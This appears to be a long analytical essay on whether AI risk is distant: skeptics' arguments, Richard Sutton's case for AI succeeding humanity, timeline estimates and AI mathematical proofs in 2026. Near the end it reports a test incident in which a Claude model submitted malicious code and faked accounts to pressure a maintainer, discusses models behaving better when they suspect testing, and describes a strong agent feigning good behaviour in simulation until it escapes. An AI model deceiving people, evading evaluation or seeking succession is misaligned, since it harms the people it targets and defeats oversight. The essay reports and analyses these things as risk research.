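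Sutton also told Patel that nothing in today's deep learning makes a network generalise well to new situations, and that networks that do so have been adjusted by researchers until they did. He was explaining what prevents agents from becoming more capable. But an agent's learned values have to generalise too, and if its abilities generalised before its values did, the result would be the "sharp left turn" that Soares described.

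### Succession to AI

LeCun expects people to stay in control of AI, and Byrnes thinks losing control would probably kill them. Sutton expects people to lose control and thinks they can welcome it. He told Patel that AIs or augmented humans will inevitably succeed ordinary humans. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole or could get it to agree on a plan, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

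He sees this as a major transition in the history of the universe, which went from dust to stars, then to planets and life. People, animals and plants make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, but people will understand the minds they design, and those minds will design others. He titled a 2025 talk on the subject *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*. He thinks people can choose to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

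Sutton accepts that some kinds of succession would be bad, and he wants change to be voluntary. But he dislikes what he calls a feeling of entitlement, the idea that people should always get their way because they were here first. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to replacing it.

Patel accepted all four steps but still objected. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, yet nobody would feel comfortable handing the future to a generation of Nazis just because they were family. He added that a Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what would replace him. Patel suggested treating AIs as parents treat children. Parents needn't plan a child's career, but they can teach the child to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton first asked whether there were any universal values to teach. He then acknowledged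 that people do try to teach their children general principles, and repeated that change should not be imposed on anyone.

Sutton's condition that succession be voluntary is hard to combine with the rest of his view, because it requires AIs that respect a refusal even when they are powerful enough to ignore it. Somebody would have to design them to do that, and Byrnes says nobody can do this yet. Sutton's four steps concern who will hold power, not how the new holders will treat everyone else, which would matter to people whether or not they thought of the AIs as their children.

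In another talk, Sutton asked whether people who fear AIs that don't exist yet are just distrusting "the other". Byrnes replied that the *Era of Experience* paper is itself full of reasoning about AIs that don't exist yet. He added that Native Americans would have been right to distrust the Europeans, who could gain from trading with them but gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their land. Byrnes wants AIs to feel about people the way most working adults feel about their retired parents, whom they could rob but don't, because they like having them around.

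Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a worldwide dictatorship. That would explain how Sutton can describe human extinction as a likely part of the future he hopes for and still deny that he is arguing for extinction. Byrnes accepts the denial, and says people could instead work out how to make a superintelligence care about them before they build one.

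Silver hasn't adopted Sutton's view on succession. Byrnes notes that Silver has backed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and criticises him for not working on that problem as hard as he worked on AlphaGo.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton now each have a company. Silver's departure from DeepMind became public in January 2026, when Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported that he was founding Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round ever. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, lists its senior hires, including three who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Sovereign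 AI, a British government fund, has also invested. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports a deal to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner". *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, who invested in the company for Sequoia Capital, describes a system that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. Greenblatt expected developers of a new kind of AI to mix in imitation because it would bring results sooner, but Ineffable plans to do without it. Its agents would therefore lack the human habits that Byrnes thinks make language models fairly safe.

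Silver proposes to make the agents safer by developing them in simulations, where his team can watch how they treat others, including less intelligent beings. He told *WIRED*, in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), that "we can actually see what kind of behavior emerges". This is a useful experiment because weak agents probably won't hide what they are doing. If they turned out kind without any reward for kindness, Byrnes would have to explain why. But it is a poor safeguard against a strong agent, which might realise that it was in a simulation and behave well until it got out. Learning in simulation also weakens the limit on the pace of progress that Silver and Sutton described, since simulated experience can run much faster than the real world.

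Sutton left Keen, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In November, Javed announced an investment led by Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners, but they haven't disclosed the amount (*Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, 2026).

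Oak aims to build an agent with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) that this is impossible with current hardware, because storing the weights alone would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton calculates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already use less than 2,000 watts, which is roughly the power of three H100s. Oak's founders, like Byrnes, therefore expect a successor that would run on very little hardware.

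They plan to start with learning that doesn't erase what the network already knows. The network would learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely change when new data arrives. Their "continual backprop" algorithm also keeps adding new units with random weights, because an ordinary network gradually loses the variety it started with. Sutton hopes to combine these methods within a couple of years. The later stages, in which the agent would form its own abstract concepts and plan with them, are further off. Javed warns that results will get worse before they get better, which he thinks is why the big companies won't try this approach.

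Asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak succeeded, Sutton said "I don't think that's true at all" and predicted that the world would become more exciting for them. Neither he nor Javed described a plan for what goals the agent should have or how people would correct it.

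## Skeptics who conclude that the danger is far off

LeCun, Silver and Sutton are each building a successor to language models. Many other skeptics build nothing, and go straight from the limits of language models to the conclusion that nobody needs to worry about AI taking over. Written out, their inference is:

1. Language models won't become AGI.
2. AGI will therefore need a kind of machine that nobody has built yet.
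3. That machine will take a long time to arrive, or it will be safe, or both.
4. So there is no need to worry now.

Skeptics who conclude that the danger is far off usually leave out the third line. Byrnes accepts the first two but thinks brain-like AGI could arrive soon and would be ruthless.

Language models could keep improving even if the first line is true. In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* comparing them to chess programs. Each new version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but nobody expects it to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things without ever learning to do others that AGI needs.

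### Sarah Constantin's change of mind

In April 2023, the writer Sarah Constantin published "Why I am not an AI doomer". A doomer is someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity. Constantin agreed with doomers about nearly everything, and Byrnes thought she should have picked a different title. She accepted that AGI is possible, that it "by default, kills us all", and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She denied only that this would happen soon, through bigger language models.

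Constantin argued that a dangerous machine would need agency, the ability to pursue goals coherently and persistently. It would have to understand the world as well as the words people use about it, including the effects of its own actions, and keep a goal even when its concepts changed. Her example was a chess engine trained on one way of representing the board, which generally can't apply that training to another. She didn't think machine learning was on course to provide any of these abilities, and expected them to take more than ten years.

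Byrnes's summary of the essay is fair, but it leaves out what Constantin hoped people would do with the time. She expected the missing ideas to come from a few "maverick dreamer types" rather than from the many engineers improving neural networks. She thought it might be quite practical to find these people and persuade them not to push their theories too hard.

So Constantin's argument depended on the new machine being slow to arrive and its inventors being few and open to persuasion. She never claimed the machine would be safe. One reader was sad that she had conceded the wrong half of the argument, and said that anyone who thought alignment was very hard should be very worried even if AGI was a long way off. Another expected investment in AI to grow so much within a decade that top researchers would be working on whatever AI still lacked.

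Constantin later came to much the same view. In *Rethinking AI*, she says she no longer stands by the 2023 essay, mostly because she had misjudged the industry. She had thought nobody would pay to develop AI-trained robots while chatbots were so much easier to sell, but then Figure AI raised $675 million and Skild reportedly raised close to $300 million. She had also assumed that working outside the prevailing method was "career suicide", and that anyone insightful enough to see what language models lacked would have the sense not to build a superintelligence. She has since met people who seem insightful and want to build one. The billion-dollar investments in LeCun's and Silver's companies support her revised view that such people can get funding.

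She still doubts that a model trained only on digital data could invent molecular nanotechnology, because she thinks mastering the physical world takes experiments. But she now expects the industry to create minds as fully intelligent as ours, "sooner-or-later".

She also became less sure that AGI would be dangerous. In 2023 she granted that it would kill everyone by default, but in the later essay she says she doesn't know what to expect. She wonders, for example, whether a machine with a rigid goal would cope badly with the real world, and whether customers' choices push developers towards friendly AI. She says she still isn't worried "on an emotional level", though she has given up her main earlier reason for not worrying.

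### What Venkatesh Rao actually argued

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao accepts that killer drones and faulty trading programs are real dangers, but says engineers can manage them as they manage the risk of a bridge collapsing. He thinks a special fear of superintelligence makes no more sense than a fear of ghosts. Byrnes summarised the essay differently, as a long argument that a powerful AI would need a robot body.

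Rao's reason is that words like "intelligence" and "intention", as people use them when they worry about AI, refer to something real only in a being that has experiences, one that there is "something it is like" to be, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. A child becomes such a being by sensing an actual world and learning to divide it into self and everything else. Rao calls the text of the internet a "junk-heap" from which no model could learn that division, and so compares a superintelligent GPT to Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue. Rao also argues that even a printed bus schedule arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead, so planning further ahead would not make a model intelligent in this sense.

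Rao then asks how someone might build an AI worth fearing. He suggests a robot body, which would give the AI a place in the world and something to protect. But he says a body is just one way to do it, and he allows that there may already be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, which never had one. Byrnes missed this, and he is closer to Rao on this point than he suggests. He finds it very hard to imagine that a literal body is necessary, though he thinks an AI probably needs some actions it can take, even if they are only things like opening a document at a particular page.

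Byrnes also omits Rao's estimate that the probability of an AI with a special alignment problem is "about the same as discovering that ghosts are real". Byrnes replies that people will obviously build the robot sooner or later, but that doesn't answer Rao, who doubts that building it would produce anything dangerous.

A reader asked Rao whether he thought that nobody would ever make such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. Rao conceded that "forever" is a long time, but answered that any AI with real experience of the world would still be a matter for ordinary risk management, and that aligning it would at most be like "aligning" with sharks or the virus that causes COVID-19. He thinks that more computing brings an agent diminishing returns in power over the world and that humans are already close to the limit, which he offered as part of the reason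 evolution hasn't produced anything smarter.

Rao's conclusion therefore depends on the new machine being too weak to pose an unusual danger, which doesn't follow from anything about language models. His evidence from evolution is thin, because humans have had advanced technology for only a few centuries, far too short a time for evolution to have produced a smarter species. The comparison with a virus isn't very comforting either, since COVID-19 killed millions of people without any intelligence. Another reader argued that the need for many accomplices, rather than a lack of cleverness, stops a person from taking over the US government. The person would get arrested while recruiting them, whereas an AI could copy itself.

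Byrnes's argument also works if the AI experiences nothing. A planner looks for another route when a road is closed, while a bus schedule keeps listing the same departures. LeCun's tea-carrying robot would compare the predicted results of its plans whether or not it experienced anything. Rao accepts that a thermostat has a simple kind of intention, which someone aligns with their own by setting it to 68°F. A planner could have an equally definite target and far more ways to reach it, and Byrnes worries that some of those ways would harm people.

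### Gary Marcus and regulation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, expects AGI to combine ideas from deep learning with something else, according to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Despite his doubts, Marcus signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That May, he testified to the US Senate beside OpenAI's Sam Altman and asked for safety reviews before companies release AI widely. He worried largely about systems already in use, which make things up and can produce misinformation cheaply. Constantin, who also doubted that language models would become AGI, says she mostly sympathizes with developers rather than with activists who want regulation.

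Language models could do serious harm without ever becoming AGI, so the inference can fail even if the new machine is slow and safe. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how much harm they could do. One said that if an AI outperforms people at nearly everything, it hardly matters if a few odd tasks take it another ten years to master. Another replied that an AI that needs human supervision to learn each new task might automate 90% of intellectual labour but couldn't improve itself and take over the world. If the second reader is right, the limits of language models offer some protection against extinction but do very little to prevent unemployment.

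| | What AGI would need | Why that is reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| **Constantin in 2023** | Agency | It will be slow to arrive, and its few inventors may listen |
| **Rao** | Experience of a world | It almost certainly won't be unusually powerful |
| **LeCun** | Planning with a world model | Built-in objectives will keep it safe |
| **Marcus** | Deep learning plus something else | He doesn't find it reassuring |

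### Alexander's estimate of the wait

In his essay, Alexander replies to people who expect a long delay by asking how different AGI would have to be from a language model. LeCun thinks AGI could still use deep learning, so reaching it might take one more advance as big as the transformer of 2017. Someone who thinks the field went wrong earlier might think AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010.

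To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. He gives only the results, but they follow from a simple formula:

probability of waiting more than t years = age ÷ (age + t)

The age is the number of years since the last advance of the same size. The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the gap between that advance and the next, so there is an even chance that less than half of the gap has passed and the remaining wait is longer than the age. For an age of 9 years, the median remaining wait is therefore 9 years. There is also a 25% chance that more than three-quarters of the gap has passed, which would leave less than 3 years.

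The table applies the formula to four of the advances on Alexander's list. He used only the transformer and deep learning.

| Advance needed | Last one | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as chain-of-thought reasoning | 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| As big as the transformer | 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
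| As big as deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| As big as the multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes that even these skeptics should allow a 25% chance that the new paradigm will arrive within three to five years. He thinks it will probably arrive sooner than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AIs will increasingly help them.

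The result depends heavily on which past advance someone chooses for comparison. If AGI needs only something like chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, the median wait is two years. If it needs something as basic as the multi-layer perceptron, the first network with several layers, the median wait is 59 years. The formula doesn't show which comparison is right, and people who disagree about what language models lack will choose different ones. The next big advance also might not be the one AGI needs.

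Alexander's own dates show how far off the formula's median can be. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the formula would have given a median wait of 9 years for the next advance of that size. If that advance was deep learning, it took 34 years, 25 more than the median. This doesn't refute the formula, which allowed a 21% chance of a wait at least that long.

Still, Alexander doesn't need a precise date, because he is arguing against people who are confident that AGI is far off. They would have to justify that confidence by explaining why the next advance should take as long as the slowest ones in the past. Byrnes argues that imitation can't produce continual learning. He didn't mean this to be comforting, but one reader had taken comfort from it, since nobody could predict how long it would take to get around the problem. After reading Alexander's essay, the reader wrote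 on Astral Codex Ten that there was now no escape.

Alexander adds that a new paradigm might cause little delay. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build bigger systems, and those systems now exist. If language models stopped improving, he expects the big laboratories to spend a few confused months trying ideas they already have, then resume progress at the old pace. This is more speculative, because it assumes that one of those ideas works and produces good results quickly. Oak Lab's Khurram Javed expects his approach to give worse results before it gives better ones, so a laboratory might well abandon something like it after a few months.

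### What a delay is worth

If an AI built in 2031 would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, the same AI built in 2061 would have the same chance unless people had learned more about safety in the meantime. The delay would give people thirty more years of life, which is a large benefit, and time to work out how to make the AI care about them. But they would have to use that time for research, and people who have decided there is no need to worry are unlikely to fund it. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that even if AGI were known to be many decades away, people should already be working frantically on alignment.

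## What language models did in 2025 and 2026, and what it shows about the premise

LeCun, Byrnes and the skeptics who see nothing to worry about share a premise, that language models won't become AGI. Most of them adopted it before the autumn of 2026, when AI systems settled two of the most famous open problems in mathematics within eleven weeks. Here are some of the skeptics' predictions and what had happened by early December:

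| Who and when | What language models wouldn't do | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin, April 2023 | Pursue goals coherently and persistently before about 2033 | The best models succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours |
| Silver and Sutton, April 2025 | Discover things for themselves | Hundreds of new theorems |
| Byrnes, June 2025 | Found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help | No known case |
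| Byrnes, March 2026 | Build one new science on another in a sealed box | Nobody has tried it |
| Byrnes, June 2026 | Match people at inventing a new kind of AI | No known case |
| LeCun, October 2026 | Reliably predict the physical results of actions | Robots still can't do a ten-year-old's chores, according to LeCun |

Constantin has withdrawn her prediction. Silver and Sutton could reply that they meant models that learn only from human data, whereas developers now also train models by reward, especially on mathematics. Byrnes's predictions still stand, but two of them are less than a year old.

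### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, rates them by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's tasks are mostly software. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

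If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028 and five working years by the middle of 2029. Someone might need roughly five years to build the company Byrnes described. But the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers METR can check more quickly than anyone could check a business strategy. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work in which each step depends on the last. At that rate, a model would complete ten such tasks in a row, without retries, about once in a thousand attempts.

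Byrnes said in early 2026 that language models had achieved more than he would have guessed beforehand if forced to. He warned against generalising from their success at coding, because AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and practice problems, and have worked especially hard on code. His explanation accounts less well for METR's finding that the models also improved on tasks that are hard to score.

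If fixed weights limit language models as he believes, their time horizons should keep growing for work that recombines familiar ideas but stall for work that builds on new ones. A single horizon for all tasks can't show this difference, and a 27-hour job rarely requires anyone to invent a concept and then rely on it for months.

### From competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, according to Fortune (2026). Their contributions to research were still modest. In spring 2025, a team of mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and did worse on the other eight. Team member Javier Gómez-Serrano said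 an expert might have found any one of the results in a few months.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, but the model showed that it can grow faster than that. In August, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on how prime numbers are distributed. Scientific American reported that neither people nor AI had come any closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about primes.

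The next result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether their solutions can "blow up", with some point in the fluid reaching infinite speed. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging almost five million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean so that a computer could check it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

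The agents worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. Byrnes's sealed-box test would also last a century, but a datacenter of AIs would each run for the full century, and they would have to find their own questions.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 377 more results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Both hypotheses concern the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it equals zero), which determine how regularly the primes are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown only that they lie less than 1/2 away from it. The AI proof shows that they lie at most 3/8 away, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

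On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the proof passes several proof-checking programs. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that needs no outside force.

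Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. At a dinner the night before, a guest had asked Aaronson whether it would take AI several more years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for the 2040s as recently as July, and for 2035 a week before the proof appeared, though he cautions that many forecasters don't update their predictions.

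Byrnes said in 2025 that the proof might turn out to be simple, even though a million-dollar prize hadn't produced one. The first proof is not simple. Alpöge's attempts to write it out in words ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he expects much shorter proofs soon.

### Whether the proofs needed new concepts

For Byrnes, the question is whether language models can invent concepts and build on them. The best evidence comes from the quasi-Riemann proof, because mathematicians have worked through it. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts, but this one contains none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose own techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This supports Byrnes's point that a discovery can go unnoticed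 among familiar ideas for a long time. But it also makes it more likely that language models will find such discoveries, whereas he expected people to do most of that work.

The Navier–Stokes proof relies on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years:

1. They started with a flow that behaves well everywhere, driven by a smooth outside force.
2. They added an infinite series of further flows, or layers, each of them also well behaved.
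3. They showed that all the layers together blow up.
4. The combined force, however, came out rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

The agents found a way to keep the combined force smooth. That was a hard problem, but people had already reduced the question to it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI adopted this method after hearing that he and Alpöge were making progress with it. Bubeck denied that their work influenced OpenAI and said the company hadn't prompted its models with their proofs. Neither of them claims that an AI came up with the strategy.

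Other mathematicians have seen more originality. James Maynard of Oxford said the August problem had needed "a new real idea", which Claude's paper seemed to supply. Physics World reports that OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture by applying algebraic number theory to an elementary question in geometry. In OpenAI's announcement of the result, the number theorist Arul Shankar said that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas".

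The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest to judge because nobody has read all of it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest puts an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The second shows that a zero on one side of Riemann's line would break that limit. The third uses a known symmetry to rule out zeros on the other side.

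The first stage uses theta lifts, an established technique for carrying highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested using a chain of them whose length is the square root of the size of the sum. For primes up to a million, that means about 1,000 lifts, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

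A chain of 1,000 theta lifts is a new idea about how to use a known tool. An eigenvector, by contrast, is a concept in Byrnes's sense, because it let later mathematicians ask and answer whole families of questions. Language models have produced several new ideas, but so far there is no clear case of a new concept that other people have started to use. It may be too early to tell, since those 17 million lines could contain a concept that mathematicians will recognize only as they work through them.

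The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown making a similar point about his company's model, Astra, which he said "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Olle Häggström finds this kind of answer exasperating. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026), he describes a fellow researcher who told him, less than a week after the proof, that AI can't be creative because it has never thought of a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström accuses such people of moving the goalposts. The accusation may be fair to that researcher, but Byrnes published the sealed-box test eight months before the proof.

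The dates in the Riemann work are harder for Byrnes to explain. By Alpöge's account, the work began with a determinant that OpenAI published on 6 October and ended with the proof on 16 November. Claude therefore helped to extend an AI-generated result that was at most six weeks old and probably too recent to be in its pretraining text. Earlier in the year, Byrnes had said that a language model might be able to come up with something like schemes, the concept Alexander Grothendieck used to rebuild a large part of geometry. But he didn't think it could then spend months exploring and building on schemes if they existed only in its context window. Building on a new result for six weeks comes close to what he thought a model couldn't do.

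But Claude had help that the AIs in the sealed box wouldn't have. Alpöge brought together two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. He says Claude began to outpace him only after that. His own brain was learning throughout those six weeks. They could also use Lean to check which steps were right, and most sciences have nothing like it.

### What Byrnes claims now

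Byrnes wrote the note comparing language models to chess engines in June 2026, before most of these results. He still agreed with the argument of his 2023 post but attributed the word "plateau" to "sloppy thinking". In his example, a chess engine's score on a test made up equally of chess puzzles and sports trivia would level off at 50%, even though the engine was still getting better at chess. His revised claim is only that language models will always be bad at some of the things required for AGI.

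One reader asked Byrnes whether his use of "language models" included models that developers train heavily by reward on many kinds of task. Byrnes said it did, since that is what everyone means by the term in 2026. He added that he has never published his full case against language models and doesn't plan to. He also thought language models might conceivably take over the world or kill everyone without becoming superintelligent, though he would bet against it.

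The chess comparison correctly shows that improvement at one thing needn't bring improvement at another, but it understates how broad language models are. Unlike Stockfish, which only plays chess, the same general-purpose models have improved at mathematics and software together. Byrnes is right that a gap could remain, but it has been narrowing, and his revised claim doesn't fully list the abilities that models would still lack.

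In his December review, two weeks after the Riemann announcement, Byrnes copied his description of the threat from the year before "with minor updates" and still wrote that the brain's learning algorithm is more powerful than language models. This is consistent, since he had never said that an expert working with Claude and a proof checker couldn't produce such a result. For the same reason, another famous theorem proved this way, or a month-long time horizon for coding, would do little to refute him.

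Byrnes once guessed, though he wasn't completely sure, that if he spent a year inventing an unusual programming language and kept it off the internet, Anthropic's coding agent would be worse at using it than he was. Anyone could test this cheaply by giving a model the manual, letting it write as many notes as it wanted, and setting problems less and less like the manual's examples. If the model kept up with the language's inventor, Byrnes would have to explain how it had learned so much while its weights stayed fixed.

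A LessWrong commenter suggested watching what mathematicians do with AI-written proofs. The commenter would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began finding lots of interesting concepts in the models' reasoning and using them in further theory. A small version of the sealed box would be more informative. Researchers could run a group of agents for a few months with no human guidance or new human text, then ask experts whether the later work depended on concepts the agents had invented earlier. If it did, and the agents kept building new concepts on earlier ones, the revised claim would be mostly refuted.

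The premise could also be true but matter less than skeptics think. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which includes improving AI. If language models help invent their successor more than Byrnes expects, the machine he fears might arrive sooner, even if they never become AGI themselves.

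### How the models behaved

Byrnes expects models to lie and cheat more as they are trained more on task success, because that training rewards whatever works. The mathematical results are weak evidence about this, since Lean leaves few ways to cheat. A model could still prove a subtly different statement from the intended one, or exploit a bug in the small program that checks proofs. Eight days before the Riemann announcement, Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any such proof, and two of them covered these loopholes. Torres says the Lean community's checks corresponded to all four.

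In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) agrees that the proof means powerful AI will arrive soon but doesn't think it should make anyone more pessimistic about the outcome. He calls it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world. He also says that the "sharp left turn" didn't happen, because the models kept behaving well even as their abilities extended very far.

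An incident in July 2026 makes that second point harder to accept. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

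*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the institute's replay of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. But when the researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Byrnes's observer in the ice cream queue knew what Ahmed wanted without wanting it too. Similarly, the model could identify the attack as harmful, but this didn't change what it did. LeCun blames badly designed sandboxes for other incidents that year. The open internet connection in this one was also a sandbox problem, but it doesn't explain why the model would deceive a stranger.

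The incident also doesn't show that reinforcement learning gave the model its tendency to attack. Human text contains many examples of hackers using fake accounts, so the model could have learned the behaviour by imitation and produced it because the test was about hacking. Anthropic could test this by running the same scenario on versions of one model that had received different amounts of reinforcement learning. If attacks became more frequent with more reinforcement learning, that would support Byrnes's prediction much better than one model's bad behaviour does.

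Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the drop may not be evidence against him. As an invented example, suppose an older model never suspects a test and attacks in 40% of runs. A newer one suspects a test in 60% of runs and attacks in 5% of those, but still attacks in 40% of the others. Its overall rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%, less than half the older model's, though it behaves no better when it thinks the situation is real. The Claude models may have genuinely improved. Researchers could compare only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, but it might suspect one without saying so.

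A real improvement wouldn't refute Byrnes either, since he already expected companies to correct flagrant lying. His prediction about reward training is hard to test on released models because developers penalise the misbehaviour they find before anyone else can measure it.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through bad goals. METR's best guess was that the claim is true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public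 evidence suggested, based on examples that don't appear in the public version.

This weakens Snider's argument, because models that can't yet cause catastrophic harm would have the same good record even if they would cause it given the ability. Their limited ability will also stop being reassuring as they improve. At the rate METR reported in November, time horizons had already more than doubled since July.

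Every model in these cases learned from human text before it was trained with rewards. Byrnes can therefore credit the text for good behavior, and someone more hopeful about other designs can blame it for bad behavior. LeCun's planner and Byrnes's brain-like AGI would get their motives from a cost or reward function, so we can learn very little about either from how language models have behaved. A more direct test would train two agents with the same rewards, one starting from a pretrained language model and the other from random weights, then give both the same opportunity to deceive a stranger. Nobody can run this test yet, because no agent trained from random weights is capable enough to open a fake account.
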